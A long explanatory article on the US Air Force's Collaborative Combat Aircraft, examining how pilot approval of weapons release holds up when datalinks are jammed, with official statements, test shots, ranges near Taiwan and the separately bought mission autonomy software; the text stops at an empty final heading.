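# Pilot authority over Collaborative Combat Aircraft when datalinks are jammed in the Western Pacific

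## The aircraft, the pilots and the distances

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is buying to fight alongside its crewed fighters, whose pilots give them orders by radio. Onboard software flies each CCA, whereas crews on the ground steer the MQ-9 Reaper drone by hand. The Air Force ordered two types of CCA into production in June 2026. Mikayla Easley's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (DefenseScoop, 2026) describes the programme as a linchpin of the service's plans for the Indo-Pacific. Any serious opponent there would try to break the radio connection between the pilots and the CCA.

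The first argument for CCA is that a fighter carries few missiles. An F-22 Raptor on an air-to-air mission carries six AIM-120s (radar-guided missiles for distant targets) and two short-range AIM-9 Sidewinders, according to the U.S. Air Force's *F-22 Raptor* fact sheet. A CCA flying ahead of it adds more missiles and a second set of sensors closer to the enemy. Some versions could carry jammers. A CCA can also go where a commander would hesitate to send a pilot. Any missile the enemy fires at it is one fewer to fire at the F-22 behind it, so the CCA acts as a decoy even if nobody planned it as one.

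That is the wish list for the whole fleet, but the first batch, Increment 1, is narrower. Air Force Chief of Staff Kenneth Wilsbach told reporters in September 2026 that "Inc 1 is air-to-air", according to Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes*. He left open whether the next batch would attack ground targets or carry more sensors. The aircraft discussed here are therefore primarily missile carriers.

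### The two types

General Atomics, which also makes the Reaper, builds the FQ-42 Vengeance. Journalists writing before September 2026 often call it "Dark Merlin". Anduril Industries builds the FQ-44 Fury. *Air Force designates two Mission Design Series for collaborative combat aircraft* (2025) explains that F stands for fighter, Q for an unmanned aircraft and a leading Y for a prototype, so a YFQ-44A is the test version of the FQ-44A. The Vengeance prototype first flew in August 2025 and the Fury prototype in October 2025.

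According to Sandboxx, the Fury is roughly 20 feet long, about a third the length of an F-22, with a 17-foot wingspan and one turbofan engine of some 4,000 pounds of thrust, enough to push it to just under the speed of sound with an intended load of two AIM-120s. The online *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* adds a ceiling of 50,000 feet, marks all its figures as estimates, and gives no range. As of March 2026, it had no figures at all for the Vengeance, so any detailed comparison of the two is guesswork. Still, TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production* (2026) describes the designs as very different and gives that as a reason to buy both, because a mixed fleet spreads the risk and gives commanders more options.

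A YFQ-42A prototype crashed shortly after take-off in California in April 2026. General Atomics stopped test flights for about six weeks, then resumed them with a software fix. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs fighter acquisition for the Air Force, told reporters that the crash played no part in the decision to buy from two companies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* (2026).

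The production contracts date from June 17, 2026, and cover the first three lots of aircraft. Helfrich did not disclose how the lots are divided between the companies, and the price is classified. He said the service was meeting or beating its goal of roughly $30 million per aircraft, a third of the cost of an F-35. Defense Daily reports a lower Air Force estimate of $20 million for the air vehicle without mission equipment.

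Public statements give three fleet sizes for different dates. In its June release, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the Air Force cited more than 150 CCA by the end of the decade and approximately 1,000 eventually. In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said he intended to have at least 500 in service by 2032. Going from 150 to 500 in two or three years would require roughly 115 to 175 new aircraft a year. Anduril says it aims to build 150 a year on its own, so the target is not implausible on paper.

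The figure of 500 is best read as a goal with a target date, because it depends on funding. The Air Force asked Congress for $996.5 million in fiscal 2027 to start buying CCA, plus about $1.37 billion for research and development. When MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* (2026) appeared, Congress had not approved that request and was funding the government through a stopgap that ran to December 11.

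### The pilot in charge

The first pilots to direct CCA from the air will fly the F-22, with the F-35 and the planned F-47 due to follow. The Air Force called the F-22 the "threshold platform" for CCA in a report to Congress, according to Everstine's Aviation Week article *USAF: F-22 ‘Threshold’ Aircraft For CCAs, Others In Consideration*. In Pentagon purchasing, a threshold is the minimum a programme must achieve.

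In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the Air Force sought just over $12.2 million for 142 tablets and their cables, which F-22 pilots would use to control Collaborative Combat Aircraft. That is about $86,000 a set, according to TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2025). The request would cover all but one of the 143 F-22s that the service counted as combat-capable, out of a total of 185. The F-22 has a single seat, so the pilot would have to operate the tablet while flying the fighter.

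In October 2026 the arrangement worked in the air with a real CCA. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reported that an F-22 pilot gave high-level orders to a YFQ-44A, whose software interpreted them and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. This is the relationship that the Air Force wants. In the slides of its briefing *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* it describes the aircraft as "battle managed" in teams and not "flown", with commands that express what the pilot intends. (How the software gets from an intention to a turn or a missile launch is a subject of its own.)

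The same slides show several people sharing control of one aircraft during a mission. Maintenance crews launch it, command centres keep track of it remotely, and people on more than one kind of platform can direct it tactically. An operator, meaning anyone with authority to direct a CCA, might therefore be in a fighter, in another aircraft or on the ground. The controlling pilot matters most here because that pilot is nearest the fight.

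The number of CCA that one pilot will direct is not settled. Trevithick (2026) notes in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that proposals have ranged from three to eight for each crewed fighter. If each CCA carries two AIM-120s, three would add six missiles to the six on an F-22, and eight would add sixteen. With eight, most of the pilot's missiles would be on aircraft that the pilot can reach only by radio.

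### An engagement, step by step

Most modern air combat planning assumes fights beyond visual range, in which each side sees the other only on its sensors. The Air Force describes the F-22 pilot's part in such a fight as being able to "locate, track, identify, shoot and kill". The breakdown below divides this sequence into smaller steps for a pilot working with a CCA, because the pilot and the missile are in different aircraft and some steps require communication between them. It follows general practice with radar-guided missiles. The Air Force has published only part of how it will divide the work for CCA.

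| Step | What happens | Does a message have to pass between pilot and CCA? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | A radar or infrared sensor picks up something in the air | Only if the pilot is to know what the CCA has found, or the reverse |
| Track | Repeated measurements give its position, course and speed | Continuously, if the aircraft pool their measurements |
| Identify | The pilot or the software settles whether it is hostile, friendly or civilian | Usually, since the evidence may sit in several aircraft |
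| Assign | The pilot decides which aircraft takes which target | Yes, from pilot to CCA |
| Approve | The pilot gives release consent: a person's approval for firing a particular weapon | Yes, from pilot to CCA |
| Fire | The CCA reaches a launch position and releases the missile | No, once the approval has arrived |
| Guide | The launching aircraft updates the missile on the target's position until the missile's own radar takes over | No, if the CCA can track the target by itself |

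Only the assignment and the approval require a message from the pilot. A CCA with a good enough radar could in principle do the other steps alone. The step in the last row also uses a radio link, but that link runs between the CCA and its missile. Jamming the pilot's link to the CCA does not necessarily jam this one.

A pilot's approval to fire can also become outdated within a minute. At its estimated top speed, the Fury covers a little over ten miles a minute, and two aircraft flying toward each other at that speed close at about 21 miles a minute. If a pilot approves a shot and then loses contact for sixty seconds, the target may have turned away or a friendly aircraft may have flown into the area.

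The Air Force has run the chain through to a launch. In July 2026, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, a Fury fired an inert AIM-120 at a simulated target in what Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) calls an end-to-end strike. The test is real evidence about the last steps in the table but weaker evidence about the first three, because nobody had to find a real aircraft and work out whose it was.

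### Links, jamming and loops

A CCA receives orders and sends back sensor data over a radio connection called a datalink. No final choice of datalink for the F-22 to use with CCAs in combat has been made public. TWZ wrote in 2025 that the most likely choice was the Inter-Flight Data Link, which F-22s already use to share data with each other and which is hard to intercept or jam. The Air Force has since also been developing open-architecture datalinks for the programme.

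Jamming means transmitting radio energy so that a receiver cannot make out the signal meant for it. If a jammer blocks the CCA's receiver, the pilot's orders do not arrive, but the pilot may still have a clear picture of what the CCA is doing. If it blocks the fighter's receiver, the pilot loses that picture while the CCA can still take orders. "The link is down" can describe either situation, or both at once.

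People who argue about weapons like these usually sort them by where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing:

- With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it fires.
- With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead unless a person stops it.
- With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets and no person is in a position to approve or stop the attack.

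Officials often use "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely, as if both simply meant that a human is in charge. The difference is fairly small while the datalink works, because the pilot is watching and has the final say either way. If the link fails, a CCA that needs the pilot's approval to fire cannot fire, but one that fires unless the pilot vetoes it will go ahead, because no veto can reach it. The human on the loop is then out of the loop, even though nobody has changed a setting.

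### The distances

Almost any discussion of air operations around Taiwan includes two American bases, Kadena Air Base on the Japanese island of Okinawa and Andersen Air Force Base on Guam. Kadena is about 530 miles from the middle of the Taiwan Strait (24.5° N, 119.5° E) and Andersen is about 1,820, measured along the earth's surface.

Set against those distances, the one official figure for the range of the first CCA is informative. In May 2025 the Air Force gave them a combat radius of more than 700 miles, greater than that of the F-22 or F-35, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Reveals Range and Inventory Goals for F-47, CCAs*. Combat radius is how far an aircraft can fly out, do its job and still get home. A CCA from Kadena could reach the strait and return with something in hand, and one from Guam could not come close. (The magazine writes "miles". If the Air Force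 meant nautical miles, as aviators often do, the figure is about 805 ordinary ones, and the conclusion is the same.)

Kadena's shorter distances are an advantage over Guam, but they also put it within range of more of China's missiles. One response is to spread aircraft out. Cantwell (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, reports Air Force officers saying that CCA may not need to use the same airfields as crewed aircraft, and that the two could meet in the air. The Air Force has begun to try teaming crewed and uncrewed aircraft from Okinawa. In July 2026 it announced that it had sent an F-15EX fighter to Kadena to train with an uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a Boeing design similar to a CCA but outside the programme.

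The F-22 is more limited by range. The Air Force put the F-47's radius at more than 1,000 miles, which Air & Space Forces Magazine describes as nearly double the F-22's, so the F-22's must be somewhere above 500. From Kadena, the F-22 can fly roughly to the middle of the strait and back with little fuel left for waiting or fighting, so it needs a tanker to do more.

Tankers may have to stay far back, as may the radar aircraft that search the wider sky and report what they find to the fighters. Both are the size of airliners, easy to see on radar and bad at evading missiles. China has surface-to-air and air-to-air missiles that can reach such aircraft from well over a hundred miles away. The Taiwan Strait is only about a hundred miles wide, so launchers on the mainland cover all of it. How far back a commander would keep these aircraft depends on how many Chinese launchers and fighters are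 still working at the time, which nobody can know in advance.

Two consequences for the pilot seem likely, although both are inferred from geography and the Air Force has announced neither. First, the F-22 would run short of fuel before the CCAs do, so its pilot might have to direct them from some distance behind or turn for home while they are still on station. Second, because the big radar aircraft are far to the rear, the best view of the enemy may come from the CCAs in front, and that view reaches the pilot over the same datalink that carries the pilot's orders.

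A flight in December 2026 added some public evidence about range. Flight trackers spotted two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s leaving Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for an exercise called Emerald Flag, and later landing at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, put the journey at roughly 1,785 miles and note that neither type can refuel in flight. The Air Force confirmed the departure but withheld further details, so the evidence for the landing is the tracking data.

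The 1,785-mile flight was a one-way ferry flight, presumably at an economical speed and without combat, so it does not show that a CCA can fight that far from home. On the same fuel, an aircraft could fly out about 890 miles if it turned back immediately. Setting aside fuel for combat and a reserve would reduce that distance, which is consistent with the official figure of "more than 700". The ferry distance nearly matches the distance from Guam to the strait, so a CCA might just be able to get there from Guam, but it would have to land somewhere else afterwards.

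A pilot directing CCA near Taiwan could thus be short of fuel and far from help, with most of the available missiles on other aircraft. If the pilot's approval is sent by radio, it may not get through when the radio fails.

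## What the Air Force has promised about firing weapons

Air Force officials have said since at least November 2022 that a person will decide when a CCA fires. They have usually said so in a sentence or two, to reporters or in a press release, and the wording varies from one occasion to the next. "A human decides" can mean at least four things:

- A person approves each shot. One approval covers one missile, and a second missile needs a second approval.
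- A person picks each target. The pilot marks a particular aircraft for attack, and the software works out when to fire at it and perhaps how many missiles to use.
- A person sets the conditions. A pilot or commander lays down what kind of target the CCA may attack, where and until when, and the software attacks whatever fits.
- A person can always intervene. The software may go ahead on its own, but somebody is watching and can stop it.

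One human decision covers a single missile when a person approves shots, a single aircraft when they pick targets, and a whole class of aircraft for some period when they set conditions. A commander could combine any of these with the power to intervene. While the datalink works, a pilot might hardly notice which of these promises the Air Force had made.

### The generals in 2022

Several Air Force generals met reporters at the Pentagon in November 2022, before the service had chosen a builder for CCA or decided what the cockpit controls would look like. Maj. Gen. R. Scott Jobe, who ran plans and requirements at Air Combat Command, expected pilots to give the aircraft general commands until it was time to attack. At that point there would be "a human on the loop for the foreseeable future", according to DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*.

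Jobe probably meant that a person would pick each target, although his remark, taken literally, would give the person only a veto. Shortly afterwards he said "in or on the loop", and he described a pilot choosing a particular track, telling the CCA about it and having it engage. That procedure is a better guide to what he meant than the label he used. TWZ's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*, an account of the same briefing, says humans would stay "in the loop".

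He also told the reporters to think of a CCA as "an extension of your weapons bay". The comparison describes the pilot's authority well, because fighter pilots expect a missile to launch only on their command. It is less accurate about how that command reaches the missile. In the pilot's own bay, the signal runs through a few feet of wire, which an enemy's jammer is very unlikely to block, but the signal to a missile on a CCA has to travel miles by radio.

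Brig. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, a planner at Air Force headquarters, came closer to promising approval of each shot. If the aircraft is going to use lethal force, he said, "There will be a person that consents to weapons coming off an airplane". But in his example, the pilot consents to a target rather than to a weapon's release. A pilot looking at several contacts might tell the CCA "live, live, die", meaning that it should leave two alone and destroy the third.

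Suppose the CCA fires at the third contact and misses. If a person must approve each shot, the CCA has to ask again before firing a second missile, which it cannot do if the link has gone down. If a person only has to pick each target, the order "die" still applies and the CCA can fire again. Kunkel was not answering that question, and perhaps nobody had in 2022. His example is clearer about a fourth contact that appears later. The pilot has given no order about it, so the CCA should not fire at it on either reading.

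Jobe put some kind of time limit on most of what he said. He did not see a path "right now" to a fully autonomous aircraft that would both be effective in combat and respect American values and the law of armed conflict. He expected the approval to come from a person in a cockpit flying near the CCA, "at least early on". He based this partly on the state of the technology, and that part of his case weakens as the technology improves.

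Jobe also said that some "non-kinetic" tools (the military's term for jamming, cyberattacks and the like) could do as much damage as a missile if they went wrong, so a person might have to approve those too. He did not say which ones, and the later statements mostly leave the issue out. It is unclear whether switching on a jammer carried by a later CCA would count as firing a weapon.

### Kendall on speed and blame

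Frank Kendall, the Air Force Secretary under whom the CCA programme began, was a former human rights lawyer and strongly supported the programme. He publicly doubted whether human approval could keep up with the fighting. In December 2023 he told the Reagan Forum, a defence conference, that "If the human being is in the loop, you will lose", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024). He said people could supervise what the AI was doing, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose".

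Kendall's remark is hard to reconcile with the consent Kunkel described. By Kendall's account, a force that wants to win cannot have a person approve each shot. A person could still supervise, but Kendall advised against intervening, so the supervisor would only watch. The person's main job would then be to set the conditions before the fight starts.

Kendall's remark is limited evidence because the quoted words do not mention CCA, and "lose" could refer to one engagement or to a war. He was worried that a person might decide too slowly to survive against an opponent run entirely by computers. That worry would apply even if the datalink were perfect, so it is a different argument from the one about jamming.

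Kendall sounded more reassuring in July 2024, when he told Breaking Defense, "Our policy is to have meaningful human control of the application of force", and said the Air Force would keep it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the international debate over autonomous weapons, where it has no agreed definition, and it is compatible with all four promises. Kendall himself said the policy left "a lot of gray space", such as how certain someone must be, before committing a weapon, that the target is a threat and that the weapon will not kill civilians.

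He was more troubled by accountability. He thought the Air Force knew the laws of armed conflict and could build its systems to respect them, but he did not think anyone had settled who should be held responsible when a weapon did something unlawful. He said it could be the person who used the weapon, the designer, the tester or somebody in the chain of command.

Who is responsible for a mistaken shot depends heavily on which promise the Air Force is making. If a pilot approves a shot at a particular aircraft that turns out to be an airliner, investigators will start with the pilot and what the pilot's screen showed. If the software judged that an airliner met conditions a commander had set hours earlier, the commander can say the conditions were lawful, the designer can say the software followed them, and the tester can say nobody asked for a test of that case. Kendall wanted a discussion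 about this but did not offer an answer.

### The two shots of 2026

In early 2026, the Air Force began flying CCA with inert weapons to see how the aircraft handled. It wrote in its release on those flights, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*, that "a human retains authority over weapons release decisions" throughout development and testing. That is a fairly modest commitment, since it does not address combat.

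The first launch, by the Fury at Edwards, followed in July. The Air Force announced it on July 15, but the shot almost certainly took place on July 10. The caption to the U.S. Air Force's official photograph *Test phase* (2026) places the YFQ-44A over the Mojave Desert that day and mentions that it fired an AIM-120. The photograph of the missile leaving the aircraft, in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, has an image number beginning with 260710, the usual military format for July 10, 2026.

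The aircraft launched the missile from a rail under its wing at what the Air Force called a "digital target", which existed only as data. Gen. Wilsbach told a reporter that the missile "was tracking the target", according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). Reports differ on whether the missile was live. An Air Force spokesperson called it inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), but both descriptions may well be accurate, because "inert" often means only that a missile has no explosive warhead, and such a missile can still fly.

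In November, the YFQ-42A also fired an AIM-120 at a digital target, on the range of Naval Air Weapons Station China Lake in California. It fired the missile from an internal weapons bay, which the YFQ-44A does not have (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). General Atomics announced the shot on November 30 without giving the day it took place.

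Nobody appears to have said publicly where the person who approved either shot was, or which link carried the approval. Wilsbach declined to give more details of the July test, citing operational security. The fullest account is a statement by Mark Shushnar, Anduril's vice president for autonomous airpower, printed in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026). He said Anduril's Lattice software took in a target track, "an operator tasked the aircraft to engage the target", and the aircraft fired as instructed.

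Shushnar also called the test a "beyond-line-of-sight strike", which could describe either the operator's link or the shot. If it describes the link, the order reached the aircraft by satellite or some other relay, and the operator could have been far away. If it describes the shot, the target was out of the aircraft's own view, although that is a slightly odd description of a target that existed only as data. Shushnar's mention of a track that the software "ingested" fits the second reading a little better, because it suggests that the target's position came from outside the aircraft, but the phrase remains ambiguous.

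An F-22 pilot first controlled a Fury from the cockpit in October, so the operator for the July shot was presumably on the ground or in some other aircraft. If the operator was on the ground, the first CCA shot did not follow the arrangement Jobe described in 2022, in which approval would come from a nearby cockpit.

Even less is public about the operator in the November shot. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) is about the weapons bay and mentions neither an operator nor a link. However, in a passage quoted in Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026), the Air Force said it had used earlier flights with inert weapons to check that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. The datalink mentioned in the same passage connects the aircraft to its missile, not the pilot to the aircraft.

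The tests are good evidence that a person's order can lead to a launch, but the promise is mostly that the aircraft won't launch without one. To test that, engineers would withhold approval, or cut the link just after approval arrived, and check what the aircraft did with its missile. The Air Force's July release and General Atomics' November release describe no such trial. Engineers may still have run one, since a check for unwanted launches is an obvious thing to include in the simulated runs before the July shot.

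The July shot also can't show which promise the Air Force was keeping. With one target, one missile and one instruction, approving the shot was the same act as picking the target. If the operator had instead instructed the aircraft to "attack anything in this area", the launch would have looked the same. The difference would show up with several targets or a second missile. The exercise that Trevithick and Altman reported in December 2026, the first to put CCA into a large mock battle with crewed fighters, is the right kind of setting, but the Air Force did not mention weapons rules in its statement about the aircraft's departure.

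### Two sentences in one release

The Air Force made its firmest promise when it announced the first shot. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) calls human oversight a "foundational principle" and says that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". It adds that the decision to release any weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". This promise is not limited to the "foreseeable future" or to development and testing.

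In the next paragraph, Gen. Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons purchases, said the tests showed that CCA "can execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". So a CCA can run the employment sequence autonomously, even though it will not employ weapons autonomously.

Readers of the news coverage could easily miss the tension. Air Force Times reported the promise and quoted White, but omitted his sentence about autonomy. Trevithick quoted that sentence in full but didn't mention the promise. White had attended the 2022 briefing as the officer in charge of buying fighters, so he knew what his colleagues had said there. However, press offices often draft quotations of this kind, so he may not have chosen every word.

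The simplest way to reconcile the two statements is to separate the decision to fire from the steps that carry it out. On this reading, the operator decides that the CCA will fire at a target. The aircraft then flies to a launch position, gives the missile the target's location and releases it. Crewed fighters already work partly like this, because the pilot presses a button and computers do much of the rest. Anduril's account of the July shot fits this reading well.

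How far the reconciliation holds depends on what "parameters" means. The parameters could be as narrow as one missile at one aircraft within the next thirty seconds, or as wide as any hostile fighter inside a given area until six o'clock. White's sentence is equally true of both. In the narrow case, a person has approved the shot in the ordinary sense. In the wide case, the release decision rests "exclusively" with a person only if that person made it when drawing the area on a map, before the target appeared. Whether conditions set that early count as approval is a large question. White's wording does rule out software that sets its own limits.

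Whether the Air Force's "at all times" statement holds under jamming depends on what "command and control" means. If it means being able to send the aircraft an order, successful jamming makes the statement false. The Air Force may instead have meant a commander's authority over a unit, which is another military use of the term. That authority continues when communications are cut; a submarine under orders to stay silent is still under its fleet's command. This reading makes the statement true but nearly useless for working out whether a missile will launch.

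A third possibility is that the Air Force intends a CCA to hold its fire when it is out of contact. The operator would then remain in charge of every weapon fired, because the aircraft would fire none without the operator. This would be the most natural way to keep the promise, but the Air Force did not state it in the release.

### What a broken link does to each promise

None of the statements above mentions a lost link. The table shows where each one fits best and what happens to the promise if the pilot can no longer reach the CCA.

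| The promise | Statements that fit it best | If the link fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person approves each shot | Kunkel on consent to weapons leaving the aircraft; the July 2026 line that release decisions rest "exclusively" with an operator | No new approval can arrive, so the CCA can keep the promise only by holding fire |
| A person picks each target | Jobe's pilot choosing a track; Kunkel's "live, live, die"; Anduril's account of the first shot | The CCA may still attack targets that the pilot has already marked, but no others |
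| A person sets the conditions | White's "pilot-defined parameters"; in effect, Kendall in 2023 | The CCA can go on attacking whatever fits until the conditions expire |
| A person can always intervene | Jobe's "on the loop", taken literally; command and control "at all times" | The promise fails at once, whatever the CCA does next |

Jamming by itself breaks only the promise that a person can intervene. The Air Force can keep its other promises through any amount of jamming, but each has a different drawback. If a person must approve each shot, a CCA that cannot get approval must hold its fire, and its missile returns unused or is lost with the aircraft. If a person picks each target, the CCA may act on an order that the pilot would now want to cancel. Setting conditions for firing sacrifices the least firepower, but it also gives the least assurance that a person has thought about the aircraft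 that the missile is about to hit.

The link may fail a few seconds after the CCA receives a person's approval to fire but before the missile leaves, so the person can no longer cancel the shot. If the Air Force promises only that a person will approve each shot, the CCA may fire. If it also promises that a person can always intervene, the CCA has to stop, and the designers need a rule for how long an approval stays valid after the last contact. On a plain reading, the July release makes both promises.

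Intervening also takes more communication than approving does. A bare approval needs only a message from the pilot to the CCA. To stop a shot, the pilot must find out that the CCA is about to take it and then get an order back in time. A jammer that blocks communication in either direction can therefore defeat the pilot's veto.

### A principle, a requirement and a law

All the official statements so far are about principle. They are political commitments, and the Air Force would suffer some political damage if it publicly went back on them. But an engineer cannot design a system from the sentence "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons", because it does not specify what the aircraft must receive before it fires or how recently it must have received it.

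A design requirement would settle the question. A hypothetical one might bar the software from sending the release signal unless it has received a genuine approval for this target within the past twenty seconds. Testers could check whether a contractor's software complies. The requirement would have to apply to whoever writes the software, and Breaking Defense reports that Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing for that work. The Air Force may have such a requirement, but it told reporters in 2022 that its requirements for CCA were classified, according to TWZ, so outsiders cannot compare them with the promise.

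The Air Force's promise about CCA is stricter than the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which has never required a human in the loop, according to a 2024 Breaking Defense article. The Air Force could therefore loosen its promise without violating the directive. The US military has long had weapons that can fire without a human in the loop. The Patriot and Aegis air and missile defense systems have fully automatic modes for attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. A law would be harder to change than the promise or the directive, since Congress would have to repeal it. But when Breaking Defense reported in July 2026 on what a House committee wanted from future CCA, the list was range, speed and electrical power, with no requirement for human control of weapons.

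How the Air Force enforces the promise also matters. It could build a lock into the aircraft or order its crews not to use certain settings. A commander can change an order in minutes. A software lock could also be quick to change, given how fast the generals at the 2022 briefing hoped to rewrite CCA software. Jobe talked about changing an aircraft's behaviour between its first flight of the morning and its first of the night. Maj. Gen. Heather Pringle, who headed the Air Force Research Laboratory, wanted to "code in the morning, fly in the afternoon", or faster still. They were talking about making the aircraft smarter, and neither mentioned weapons release. But if the Air Force gets what they asked for, it will be technically able to change a rule about firing between two flights on the same day, unless it deliberately excludes that rule from fast updates.

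## What the pilot orders and what the software decides

If the Air Force wants a CCA to enforce a rule about firing, engineers have to write that rule into its software. Each CCA has two kinds of software, flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft stable, on course and safe by moving the control surfaces, managing the engine and correcting for gusts. Mission autonomy turns a pilot's tactical order into routes, positions, sensor use and attack geometry. When a pilot tells a CCA to guard a stretch of sky, the mission autonomy works out where the aircraft should be over the next few minutes, and the flight autonomy gets it there.

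Names for the two kinds of autonomy vary. Bradley (2026), in *Beyond the Airframe*, calls the first "platform autonomy" and describes the second as an AI pilot that makes tactical decisions in real time. Bradley flew F-16s and now works for Shield AI, a company that sells mission autonomy, so "AI pilot" is partly a sales term. Still, he draws the line where the Air Force does, and nearly every choice that leads up to a shot belongs to mission autonomy.

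### Software sold separately

The Air Force buys mission autonomy software and aircraft under separate contracts. In June 2026 it called this "software sold separately" and named a pool of six vendors with six-year contracts: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. It also funded Anduril, Collins and Shield AI to compete in the first of two six-month rounds, and it plans to choose a primary provider for Increment 1 by summer 2027. The choice may come sooner, since Helfrich, by then a brigadier general, said on September 28, "We are getting close to our mission autonomy down select", according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*. But a down select narrows the field, so he may have meant only that the Air Force was about to drop one of the three.

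The reasons for the split are mostly bargaining power and speed. If the company that built the aircraft also owned its tactics software, the Air Force would have to go back to that company for every change and pay what it asked. Helfrich said in February that testing with several partners "proves that we are not locked into a single solution or a single vendor" (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *Air Force Integrates A-GRA Across Multiple CCA Platforms*). Under the June contracts, the Air Force can license software from any of the six companies at any time in the six years. It pays the full fee only if operators find that the software gives them the combat capability they need.

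All of this depends on the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned interface standard that every vendor has to follow. It fixes the form of the messages between two parts of a system. When mission software sends a request in that form, such as for a turn or a radar track, any aircraft built to the standard can act on it, regardless of who built the aircraft. According to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the standard's documentation site, engineers can swap mission software between aircraft in "hours rather than months". Bradley says an upgrade could take weeks. The two figures are compatible because moving finished software to another aircraft is a smaller job than developing a new version.

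The first evidence came in February 2026. By then, Collins had put its software on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Shield AI had put its own on Anduril's YFQ-44A, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). The U.S. Air Force's release, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, treats this as proof that the approach works. It is good evidence that a software company can build to the standard and get its product onto another company's jet, but weaker evidence that software can be swapped between aircraft, since each product had gone onto only one of the two types.

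Swapping mission autonomy software complicates the promise about weapons. A CCA could fly with one company's software one day and another's the next. If the check for a pilot's approval is part of the mission autonomy, each company has to build it, and the Air Force has to test it again in every version. Engineers could instead put the check on the aircraft's side of the interface, in the computer that controls the weapons. That computer would block any release command that arrived without a valid approval, whichever company's software sent it. The second design looks much safer against a careless update. The Air Force does not appear to have said which design it uses.

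### Sidekick and Hivemind

Sidekick, autonomy software made by RTX's Collins Aerospace business, flew on the YFQ-42A for more than four hours in February 2026. According to General Atomics' statement, as summarised by Taylor in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, someone at a ground console switched on the autonomy mode, and a human operator then sent the aircraft "mission-level commands". Oxford (2026), in *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program*, adds that there was a single operator and that Sidekick generated the piloting commands itself.

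The operator therefore wasn't steering. The flight is otherwise hard to judge, because neither account lists the commands or gives their number. Four hours on three commands would show more autonomy than four hours on three hundred. Ryan Bunge of Collins mentioned "various combat-relevant tasks" without naming any. Oxford also writes that the event paired the YFQ-42A with crewed fighters. Taylor's summary mentions no fighters, and a single operator on the ground controlled the aircraft, so Oxford was probably describing the software's purpose rather than that day's flight.

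Collins says Sidekick adapts its behaviour to the pilot's working style. That may well make it pleasant to use, but two pilots who give the same order could get different manoeuvres. Testers would then have more cases to check, and pilots would find it harder to take over each other's aircraft.

Shield AI (2026) says that its Hivemind software takes the role of a human pilot or operator and, unlike an autopilot on a planned route, can go around no-fly zones and respond to unexpected conditions. Hivemind first flew on the YFQ-44A over the Mojave Desert in February 2026. Taylor (2026), in *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*, reports that the test points included handling mid-mission updates and showing "initial operational behaviors". Bradley describes the same milestone as "full mission autonomy". Both phrases come from Shield AI, and "initial" seems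 the safer description of a first flight.

The boldest claims are about working without a person, and they are company claims. Bradley writes that Hivemind understands a commander's intent and acts on it where "the datalink goes dark", but he cites no test in which anybody cut the link. Shield AI claimed in February that Hivemind can complete missions "without human intervention".

By June, Shield AI (2026) was describing Hivemind differently, writing in its announcement of the production contract that the software completes missions "as part of a human-machine team" and that its work for the Air Force would involve several aircraft operating together "under human supervision". The rest of the description had barely changed. Perhaps the press office was matching its language to the customer's policy. It seems unlikely that Hivemind lost the ability to work alone in four months, if it ever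 had it, so the customer probably chooses how much humans are involved.

### One order, followed through

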